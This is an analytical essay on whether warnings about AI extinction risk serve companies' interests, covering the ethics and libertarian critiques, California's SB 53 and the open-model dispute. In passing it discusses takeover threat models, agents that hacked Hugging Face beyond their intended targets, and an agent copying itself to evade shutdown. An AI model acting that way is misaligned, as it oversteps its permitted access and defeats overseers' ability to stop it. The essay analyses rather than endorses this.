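A financial interest makes a warning weaker evidence, or no evidence at all, but doesn't by itself make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Someone who raised their estimate of the danger from 14 to 24 per cent because of the companies' warnings, then learned that the companies would have issued them whether or not the danger was real, should return to 14 per cent, not drop to zero.

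In the bottom row, a warning would count against the danger because companies would warn more often when the risk was not serious. They might do so if they hid real dangers for fear of regulators and lawsuits, and invented impressive ones to sell weak products. A critic would need evidence of concealment, such as internal documents in which executives played down risks they believed in while promoting risks they didn't believe in.

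Many of the people who warn about AI are sincere, but a disposition to see danger can lower a likelihood ratio, as money can. Some safety researchers joined the labs because they already feared AI, and might have kept fearing it whatever the models did. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole societies. People have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and none has done so. The essay accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be evaluated separately, but suggests that so many similar predictions must have a common cause. If modern societies produce forecasts of doom about every powerful technology, one more forecast is weak evidence. However, the record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to write about a correct prediction of extinction.

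Self-interest is also a reason to discount claims that there is nothing to fear. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies use, and he has complained that doomers scare off investment. He would probably offer reassurance whether or not the risk was serious.

### How independent are Hinton and Bengio?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the obvious candidates for independent witnesses, since neither needs to sell a chatbot. Hinton worked for Google for ten years after it bought his start-up in 2013, but he left to speak more freely. Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal while many of his colleagues joined technology companies.

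They aren't entirely disinterested, however. Both owe their fame to the methods behind today's AI, so its importance adds to their own. Bengio also founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build safer AI, and alarm about AI presumably helps it raise money. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. These ties are much weaker than an executive's shares, and Tallinn can't dictate what Bengio says, but they show how small the circle of people around this subject is.

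Experts can be honest without having formed their views independently. If Hinton and Hubinger both came to fear AI by reading Nick Bostrom, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion. Prospect reports that Hinton told the BBC Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". That remark shouldn't count as a second estimate, although Hinton had given his own of 10 to 20 per cent in 2024. Outside professors also depend heavily on what the companies publish about their models.

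The best reason to give the two men's warnings some weight is that they changed their minds. Both used to think that machines more intelligent than people were at least decades away, and both said in 2023 that the latest language models had persuaded them otherwise. They didn't give this warning for most of their careers, so their decision to give it clearly depended on what they saw.

Anyone who counts Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings as evidence must also count the dissent of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and thinks the danger is exaggerated. He worked for Meta for more than a decade, so his reassurance deserves less weight too. If he deserved as much trust as the witness in the example, his dissent would bring the estimate from 24 per cent back down to 9.5 per cent.

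### Who counts as an expert

Critics object that the public hears from a selected group of people. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that politicians and journalists have few resources for questioning what technologists tell them. In the same article, Bender, who objects to reporters' awe of insiders, calls for "many different kinds of expertise". In her February 2026 lecture slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, she urged humanities scholars to "resist hierarchies of knowledge", an idea she credits to Gebru.

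This is a stronger objection than the complaint about money. If broadcasters mostly invite people who say something frightening, viewers will hear many warnings whether or not the danger is serious, and will learn almost nothing from the tenth. But a biased selection of guests doesn't make the guests wrong. Linguists know more than engineers about meaning, which bears on what a model understands. A linguist would still have to ask someone who had tested the model whether it can break into a network.

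Marcus makes a narrower point about the insiders' expertise. He considers Coxon a good witness to what people at the two companies think, and says the thread cast light on their state of mind. But he doubts that these people understand how the world works outside their technical field. He says they imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing the slightest thing about how wars work.

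Marcus's main objection is that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over the world and nobody could unplug it, someone still has to explain how it would get from there to killing every human being. He says he has never seen anyone in that camp do so with any sophistication, and he finds the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak and unconvincing. This is a real gap, because people live on remote islands and in Antarctic research stations, and a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill billions without reaching all of them. Believers reply that a cleverer opponent would find methods people can't foresee. That may be true, but people can't test a plan they can't describe. A better answer is that existential risk covers more than extinction, so a machine that permanently took control away from people would cause an existential catastrophe even if most of them survived.

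Marcus takes the risks of AI seriously. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he signed the pause letter that year but not the extinction statement, and that he wondered why anyone who really believed in an existential risk would work on the technology at all. In 2026 he wrote that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. He also blames a decade of talk about doom for making the frontier labs richer and more powerful, and says the safety research doomers funded has produced no demonstrated solution to the core problem. If he is right about the research, that is a reason to worry more about powerful AI.

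### The case that the risk is small

Showing who profits from the warnings and who gets on television does not change how likely the danger is. A critic who claims the danger is negligible needs an argument about the AI systems themselves.

That is also where people who argue directly about extinction mostly disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's science and technology podcast. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk and compared the optimistic ones with the pessimistic. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts, and differed mainly about what causes what and what will happen.

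In one comparison, Koçak and colleagues looked at LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that filter out hostile AI as a spam filter does, and expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would take extremely complex software with no bugs for a century or more, and a single failure could be final. Knowing who pays either man wouldn't settle whether such a failure could be reversed. Koçak and colleagues analysed only what the speakers said and made no claims about their motives, and one podcast can't represent the whole dispute.

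#### Seymour on goals

Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, disputes the extinction scenario based on how the models work. The scenario requires a model that picks up a goal nobody intended, then protects itself and gathers resources to achieve it. Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. It is a fixed mathematical function that a computer runs whenever someone uses it, and it has no inner life and does nothing between uses. Researchers may say it has goals because this helps them predict its output, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the "intentional stance". But a goal in this sense only describes what the model regularly produces, and a description, he argues, can't cause anything, including further goals such as self-preservation. Seymour thinks the scenario is plausible only to people who confuse this kind of goal with one that can cause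 behavior.

He interprets the attack on Hugging Face in the same way, according to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026). OpenAI had connected its models to tools that let them act on computer networks and had relaxed the safety restrictions to test them. He concludes that the programs did what people had set them up to do, rather than rebelling.

The usual answer is that harmful behaviour doesn't require inner goals. A chess program wants nothing, but it protects its king and will give up a pawn to save its queen. "It is trying to win" only describes moves that are caused by the code, but an opponent who ignores that description will still lose. In a language model, the output is caused by billions of numerical settings produced by training. If those settings lead an AI agent to copy itself before an engineer can shut it down, that is a problem whether or not "self-preservation"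 is the right word. A model's inactivity between uses is little reassurance, since the software around it can save its notes and feed them back to it for hours.

Some people who share Seymour's view of machine minds concede as much. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that AI can't decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind, but accepts that autonomous weapons could bring about the end of humanity, and calls the Hugging Face breach "extremely bad" even though no sentience was involved. It may be right to blame people for these dangers, but the weapons are just as dangerous whoever is to blame.

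Seymour's argument does expose a weak point in the scenario. A chess program has the same aim in every game, while a language model can behave very differently after a small change in its instructions. A system that kept dropping its plans would be unlikely to take over the world. Experiments are needed to find out whether future models will pursue one goal consistently, over weeks and against resistance, and the absence of an inner life doesn't settle the question. His account of Hugging Face also leaves out what alarmed people most, which was that OpenAI had set up its models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

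#### Is intelligence one thing?

Bender also has a separate argument on the merits. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Its inventors needed a label to tie together assorted projects for a grant proposal in the 1950s. They also conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture spared them from having to support it, and that the rest of their proposal relied on an unfounded assumption that learning and intelligence are computable. She is right that a chatbot has little in common with a program that predicts protein shapes. But a badly chosen name doesn't make any one program less capable or less dangerous, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

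The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which is often rude but mostly about the argument. He cites research in which one common factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar and programming. He also recalls a spoof paper "proving" that no machine could be larger than a person, since things can be big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

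Alexander deals well with the claim that comparing intelligence is meaningless. His claim that some later model will exceed human intelligence is weaker, because it extends a trend. He admits that the trend will level off eventually, and argues only that nobody has a good reason to expect this to happen just below the human level. Even if he is right, much more argument is needed to show that a machine cleverer than people would kill them.

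### Does anyone know the odds?

None of these arguments shows that the danger is zero, and under Price's rule even a very small chance of extinction requires a proper assessment. He took a crude upper limit of one in 10 million from aviation.

Suppose that a "serious" risk means a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who ignores every warning from the companies and still puts the chance that the risk is serious at 5 per cent then faces at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction, which is 5,000 times Price's limit. A critic can fairly reject the 5 per cent, since it is made up. But to get down to the limit, the critic would have to lower that estimate to 1 in 100,000, and an argument about share prices can't justify that much confidence.

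The obvious objection is that all such probabilities are guesswork. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares them to late-night dormitory talk and asks where they come from. It also links them to venture capital, where investors back ten wild plans because one might succeed. The venture capital remark is another argument from origins, but the question of where the numbers come from is a good one, because there is no record of past superintelligences to count as an insurer counts house fires.

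Surveys support the objection. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Other respondents put the chance of this happening because people couldn't control AI at 10 per cent. The second outcome is one form of the first and so can't be more likely, which means the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

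They also depend on who answers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters have no lab to promote, so their forecasts are harder to dismiss as self-serving, but they did worse than the specialists on at least one question about AI. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

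Price answers that the difference from ordinary engineering is one of degree. Nobody had run large trials of the *Challenger*'s seals in freezing weather either. People who manage risks often have to work with rough, disputed estimates taken from experts' judgement, and waiting for better ones is also a choice. This is a good reason not to treat an unknown probability as zero, but it gives us little reason to trust anyone's estimate of 10 per cent. It also makes his rule depend on the experts. When he considers the worry that people could demand attention for any imaginary catastrophe, he relies partly on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, which Bender and Marcus dispute.

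People can assess the danger without agreeing on a number or on who the experts are. Talking Points Memo rejects extinction as a way of thinking about AI, but also considers "they're just trying to scare us" too easy a reply for critics on the left. It suggests asking what would happen if a rogue system took over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locked everyone out. The grid's operators could explain how they would regain control and how long it would take, and their answer wouldn't depend on whether anyone at Anthropic stood to gain from the question.

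## How does the libertarian version of the charge differ?

Investors, Republican politicians and some AI researchers also accuse the leading firms of profiting from fear, but they expect that fear to bring too much regulation rather than too little. In their version, the firms talk about extinction so that governments will pass strict laws that large companies can afford to obey and start-ups can't. "Libertarian" is a loose label for these people, who mostly agree that the state should leave AI developers alone but disagree about much else.

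### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known account comes from Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, invests heavily in AI. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published a week after the extinction statement, applied a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle proposed forty years earlier. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was destroying society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban removed their legal competitors.

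Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive. The Baptists provide cover for the bootleggers even when they are right about the danger, so his theory, like Whittaker's, doesn't require the people giving the warnings to be lying.

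His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to stop banks from being "too big to fail". The same banks are now much larger. Hardly anyone opened a new bank in America in the years after the law, which also seems to support him. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline in new banks would have happened without the law, because of low interest rates and a weak economy.

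Andreessen also denies that AI could decide to kill anyone, because it is no more alive than a toaster. Seymour makes nearly the same argument from the left, and it has the same weakness, since software can do harm without wanting to. But Andreessen has no doubts about what AI can do. He calls it possibly the most important and best thing our civilisation has ever created, and expects it to tutor every child and help cure every disease. He wants companies of all sizes to build it as fast as they can, and open-source AI to spread without barriers, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*

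Two researchers took up the charge in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, and feared that a handful of companies would end up controlling AI. Both men were particularly worried about rules that would make developers responsible for what other people do with a model, because developers who give a model away can't control how people use it.

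Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, is more moderate. In 2024 he said some regulation was probably necessary but warned against AI monopolies. His firm organised a letter from start-ups opposing the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed that year.

In July 2024 JD Vance, then a senator, said he worried when the heads of large technology companies described terrible dangers and asked Congress to regulate quickly. He thought the resulting rules would help those companies rather than consumers, and he repeated the point as vice-president at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Senator Ted Cruz wrote the Senate's version of the ten-year ban on state AI laws, although he was among the 99 senators who voted to remove it. Later in 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

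### How a compliance cost protects a large firm

The libertarian argument relies on costs that don't grow with a company's size. Suppose a law makes every AI developer employ a safety team, pay for an audit and file reports, and that this costs each developer $5 million a year (an invented figure).

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of complying | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025% |
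| Medium-sized lab | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| Start-up | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |

The large lab would barely notice the cost, while the start-up would probably close or never open. The large lab could even profit from the law. If the missing start-ups would have taken 1 per cent of its sales, the law saves it $200 million in revenue. At a 20 per cent profit margin, that is worth $40 million a year, eight times what the law costs. Andreessen had this kind of barrier in mind when he complained about a business that requires "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", as Fortune (2023) quoted him.

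Delays also hurt start-ups more than large labs. A start-up with enough money for one more year spends a sixth of it waiting two months for approval, while a large lab can keep selling its existing models.

But a legislature can easily change the result by exempting smaller companies. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and the large lab pays $5 million, so the law slightly favours the start-up. Anyone who accuses a company of using regulation to exclude start-ups therefore needs to check the exemptions.

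There is some good evidence that regulation can favour incumbents. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied what happened when Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

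Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, gives an older example in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). America's Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in its 40 years. The board could refuse applicants permission to compete, however much they were willing to spend, so its record is a fair warning about licensing schemes like the one Altman proposed in 2023, but a poor guide to laws that only require reports.

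### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, directed the charge at a single company, Anthropic. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). 404 Media quoted a passage in which Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature".

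On 14 October 2025 Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that he also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. On a podcast in May 2025, however, he had called loss of control over a superintelligence a legitimate worry, but said people had hyped it "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

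Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". His investment firm, Greylock, owned part of Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks answered by accusing Hoffman of funding lawsuits and dirty tricks against Trump, which had no bearing on whether Anthropic was trying to exclude start-ups.

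Amodei (2025) gave a more specific reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, the California law on catastrophic risks that Newsom signed in September 2025. Amodei wrote that the law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. But most of those customers build products on Anthropic's models, and a company could want many such customers while still wanting very few start-ups to train competing models.

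#### What SB 53 requires

The text of the law mostly supports Amodei. It applies to a "frontier developer", which means anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A training run of that size cost roughly $100 million when the law passed, so very few start-ups could afford one. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model isn't covered.

The most demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report on their risk assessments and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

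Amodei was not quite right when he wrote that the law applies only to the very largest companies. A frontier developer with less revenue must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish staff who report them. These duties could affect a well-funded lab that has trained a huge model but sold little, although the law's civil penalties are aimed at the large developers. Meeting these duties costs far less than the $5 million in the example above, and a company that has just spent $100 million on training can afford it.

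### Sacks in 2026

Sacks left his White House job in March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. Hassabis and Amodei supported the idea of an AI regulator modelled on the one for stockbrokers. In August Sacks attacked the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences. He thought models would have to queue for approval while China moved ahead.

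Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies with little revenue or small training budgets. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, agreed, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even though big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is generous, since opening a restaurant doesn't take $100 million, but the cost of chips would keep most start-ups out of frontier AI even without new laws.

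In the same dispute, the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning the public against AI. He said this had encouraged opposition to data centres and made business harder for AI companies. Serazio and Marx, by contrast, say the warnings help to sell AI. Baker and the ethics critics could both be right if the warnings impress investors and alarm voters.

Sacks changed his approach on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to stop pretending that they needed a "cartel", exempt from antitrust law, or an approval process that "supersedes product liability". He argued that slowing down was simply good business, because victims could sue if one of the companies' models enabled a serious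 cyberattack, and customers were already avoiding unpredictable models.

Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". This is a good answer to any company that says it can't act without government help, and Anthropic did later delay training its next model. But a company that slows down alone has reason to fear that a competitor will overtake it. Antitrust lawyers worry about agreements between two dominant competitors to restrict their products, so Sacks was recommending something close to the cartel he had just condemned.

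On 14 September, Sacks told CBS that if Amodei thought frontier AI would end humanity, he should explain how to make it safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Sacks also claimed that politicians were encouraging the panic because of the coming elections.

The dispute resumed on 30 November, when Amodei published the second part of his essay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks objected that its rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's proposals concern the most advanced models, so their effect on these businesses would depend on how a law defined such models. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. That would slow a frontier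 lab, but not a business adapting a small model to sort its invoices.

Exempting small models would avoid the costs Sacks describes, but it may leave a real danger unregulated. Safety advocates point out that people can download some of these models and remove their safeguards.

Amodei has at least answered the objection about liability. His proposed rules would add to existing liability for harm, and companies would remain liable even if they followed every rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

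### Can both versions be right?

The table compares the versions. Neither camp is uniform, particularly on how capable AI is.

| | AI ethics critics | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Workers, marginalised groups and people subject to automated decisions | Start-ups, developers of open models and their customers |
| What the firms gain | Less scrutiny of present harms, a better reputation for their products, and weak rules they help to write | Strict rules that competitors can't afford to meet |
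| How capable AI is thought to be | Much less than the firms claim, especially according to Bender | Very capable and mostly beneficial, though LeCun doubts that language models will reach human intelligence |
| Evidence offered | Documented harms, the history of AI funding, and executives' access to politicians | The economics of regulation, examples from other industries, and the firms' lobbying |
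| What should be done | Enforce existing law, require disclosure, and give workers and the public more power | Pass few new rules, rely on product liability, and leave open models alone |

The ethics critics and the libertarians can't both be right about a rule that places no burden on companies. The White House accord has no penalties of its own, so ethics critics can call it too weak, but for the same reason it can hardly drive a start-up out of business. The licences Altman proposed could have done so, because the government would have been able to forbid a company's product.

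Ethics critics and libertarians could both be right about a law that large firms can follow more easily than everyone else. Suppose Congress let the biggest labs draft a safety standard, then required every developer to meet it. The labs would probably describe what they already do, so they wouldn't have to change anything. A start-up would have to copy procedures designed for a company with thousands of employees. Ethics critics could fairly say that the labs had written their own rules, and libertarians could fairly say that the labs had shut out competitors.

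The GDPR had something of this double effect. Websites dropped small suppliers almost at once, while privacy campaigners complained for years that Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies in Europe, was slow to punish them, though it later imposed some very large fines.

The camps disagree more sharply about remedies. Sacks admits that he doesn't know what the labs have seen in their unreleased models, but he would still let them decide when to slow down. Ethics critics would see this as companies policing themselves. Sacks would answer that the threat of lawsuits also restrains the companies, which is true for ordinary accidents but not for the largest disasters.

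### What each version predicts about a real law

SB 53 allows a rough test of both versions. If large firms were using fear of extinction to exclude competitors, one would expect the law to impose expensive duties with few exemptions, and large labs to support it while start-ups and their investors opposed it. If they were using that fear to obtain weak rules, one would expect the law to focus on distant catastrophes and let companies set their own standards, and large labs to support it in that case too.

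The law's content fits the ethics critics' version better. It covers catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but not biased hiring software. Each large developer writes its own plan for managing the risks. The state can punish a company that breaks its plan, though, so the law is stricter than a voluntary promise.

The exemptions count against the libertarian version. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, conceded after the signing that the law took some account of start-ups' needs. He still thought regulating how companies develop AI might favour the largest ones.

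The list of supporters fits poorly with both versions, because most of the leading firms did not want the law that was said to benefit them. According to Nolan, Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back the bill. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead of adding a separate Californian regime.

Anthropic could still have had a selfish reason for its support. It already published a safety policy much like the one the law requires, so it would have to change little to comply, while less careful competitors would have to change more. But those competitors would be companies its own size or larger, not the start-ups that Sacks says he is defending.

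The labs split again over a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a milder version than the one Anthropic had endorsed a few weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's version would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and would have let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI's version had none of these provisions. An ethics critic would have predicted OpenAI's choice and a libertarian would have predicted Anthropic's, at least if the stricter version contained no generous exemptions, so a theory that treats AI companies as all wanting the same thing can't explain the split.

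### Open models

Exemptions for start-ups don't settle the argument about open models. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and Trump's officials considered restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open models, but Anthropic didn't sign. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, so its signature doesn't show that it wanted them to be unrestricted.

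Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban. In a post for Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. But he wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

Equal treatment might still put open models at a disadvantage. The maker of a closed model can pass a test by promising to watch for misuse and block the people responsible, but the maker of an open model can't, because it has no access to other people's computers and can't recall what they have downloaded. Amodei gives these as reasons why open models may be more dangerous. A fair test could therefore keep the strongest open models off the market, which would benefit Anthropic even if the danger were real and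 nobody had intended that result.

Anthropic has a commercial interest to protect. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told the site that many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held" but that the commercial conflict of interest is real. His position is close to Andreessen's theory, but he doesn't treat the conflict as a reason to reject regulation.

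### Borrowed arguments

Each camp now uses arguments associated with the other. Gebru and Sacks both accuse the companies of regulatory capture, but Gebru means that they escape the law, while Sacks means that they write too much of it. Sacks also complains that METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Whittaker has for years given a similar warning about researchers who depend on the companies they study.

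Sacks and Gebru also both want to rely on product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union is about to strengthen it by treating software as a product under strict liability from 9 December. An injured person will then have to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Gebru would probably welcome this change more than most of Silicon Valley would.

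Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House on technology, has defended open models in terms that Andreessen could accept. He told Axios that losing access to the Chinese ones would be a big problem for research. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-wing magazine the *New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Noah shares Sacks's suspicion of the companies but, unlike Sacks, thinks new laws are needed.

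Both camps also blame effective altruism. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former a16z partner, has complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, an article for the conservative outlet *The Blaze*, Wilcox (2026) traces links between Anthropic's early backers and the organisations that publicise AI risk, much as Gebru did in 2022. The two identify some of the same donors, but Wilcox calls effective altruism a bizarre left-wing ideology, while Gebru connects it to eugenics and to a libertarian strain of transhumanism.

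The alliance has limits. Andreessen groups the "AI ethicist" with the "AI safety expert" and says both are "paid to be doomers". By that reasoning, Gebru and Bender are also bootleggers, although stricter rules for OpenAI would not make either of them rich. Some politicians on the left also take the extinction warnings more seriously than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the Democratic congressman Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI in response to the plan that Sacks considered too strict.

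### The accusers' own interests

Most of the people who make the libertarian charge would profit from lighter rules. Andreessen's firm, a16z, says it built its political operation to stop established companies and their allies from shutting out new ones. It presents this as a defence of start-ups in general, but it has invested in many AI start-ups itself, including Mistral, a French developer of open models. Andreessen also sits on Meta's board.

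In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks or his investment firm still held stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI while he was shaping the government's policy. He denied having a conflict of interest. Tan's firm makes its money from start-ups, and Vance was a venture capitalist before he entered politics. When LeCun accused Meta's competitors of trying to suppress open source, he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away. He has since founded his own AI company. Ng runs a fund that creates AI start-ups, but in 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so his interests are mixed.

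These interests help explain why investors in small AI companies point out that regulation can help large ones but say less about how a lack of regulation can help everyone who sells AI. They don't make the investors' calculations about compliance costs wrong.

Political spending complicates the idea of start-ups resisting large AI companies, because a start-up investor and the president of a large AI company have funded the same campaign. In 2023 Andreessen accused the heads of large AI companies of wanting strict rules to protect them from his start-ups. In August 2025 his firm, a16z, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The following February, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

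## Can present harms and extinction risk be tackled together?

While investors and AI companies were funding rival election campaigns, some researchers and politicians argued that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction should work together. These researchers and politicians think both dangers come from companies that race one another, keep their work secret and are not accountable to anyone outside.

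The two camps already agree about racing, since Gebru and Coxon have both blamed competition for weakening safeguards. Secrecy also hurts both camps, because outsiders can't check unseen training data for bias or look for dangerous abilities in a model kept secret from them.

### Present-day AI as a risk factor

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under President Biden, gave an early statement of this view in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They noted that companies were funding AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that technical work alone could not limit current or future dangers, because these depend on the institutions that build and use AI. They also thought that no group of experts, least of all technologists, should decide alone which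 risks count.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how today's AI might contribute to a catastrophe. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which might not destroy humanity by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to develop and use worse weapons.

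They then traced several routes from AI to catastrophe, none of which requires a machine more intelligent than people. Governments that fear losing an AI race may skimp on safety, build autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers. Large technology companies can resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, which matters because Ord's definition of existential risk includes a permanent dystopia.

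Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call this a hypothesis, and they don't estimate how much any of these factors raises the risk. Their claim that Alphabet's annual revenue of $183 billion would make it the 54th richest country by GDP is also misleading, because revenue, unlike GDP, includes what businesses pay their suppliers. The Australian dispute is better evidence of corporate power.

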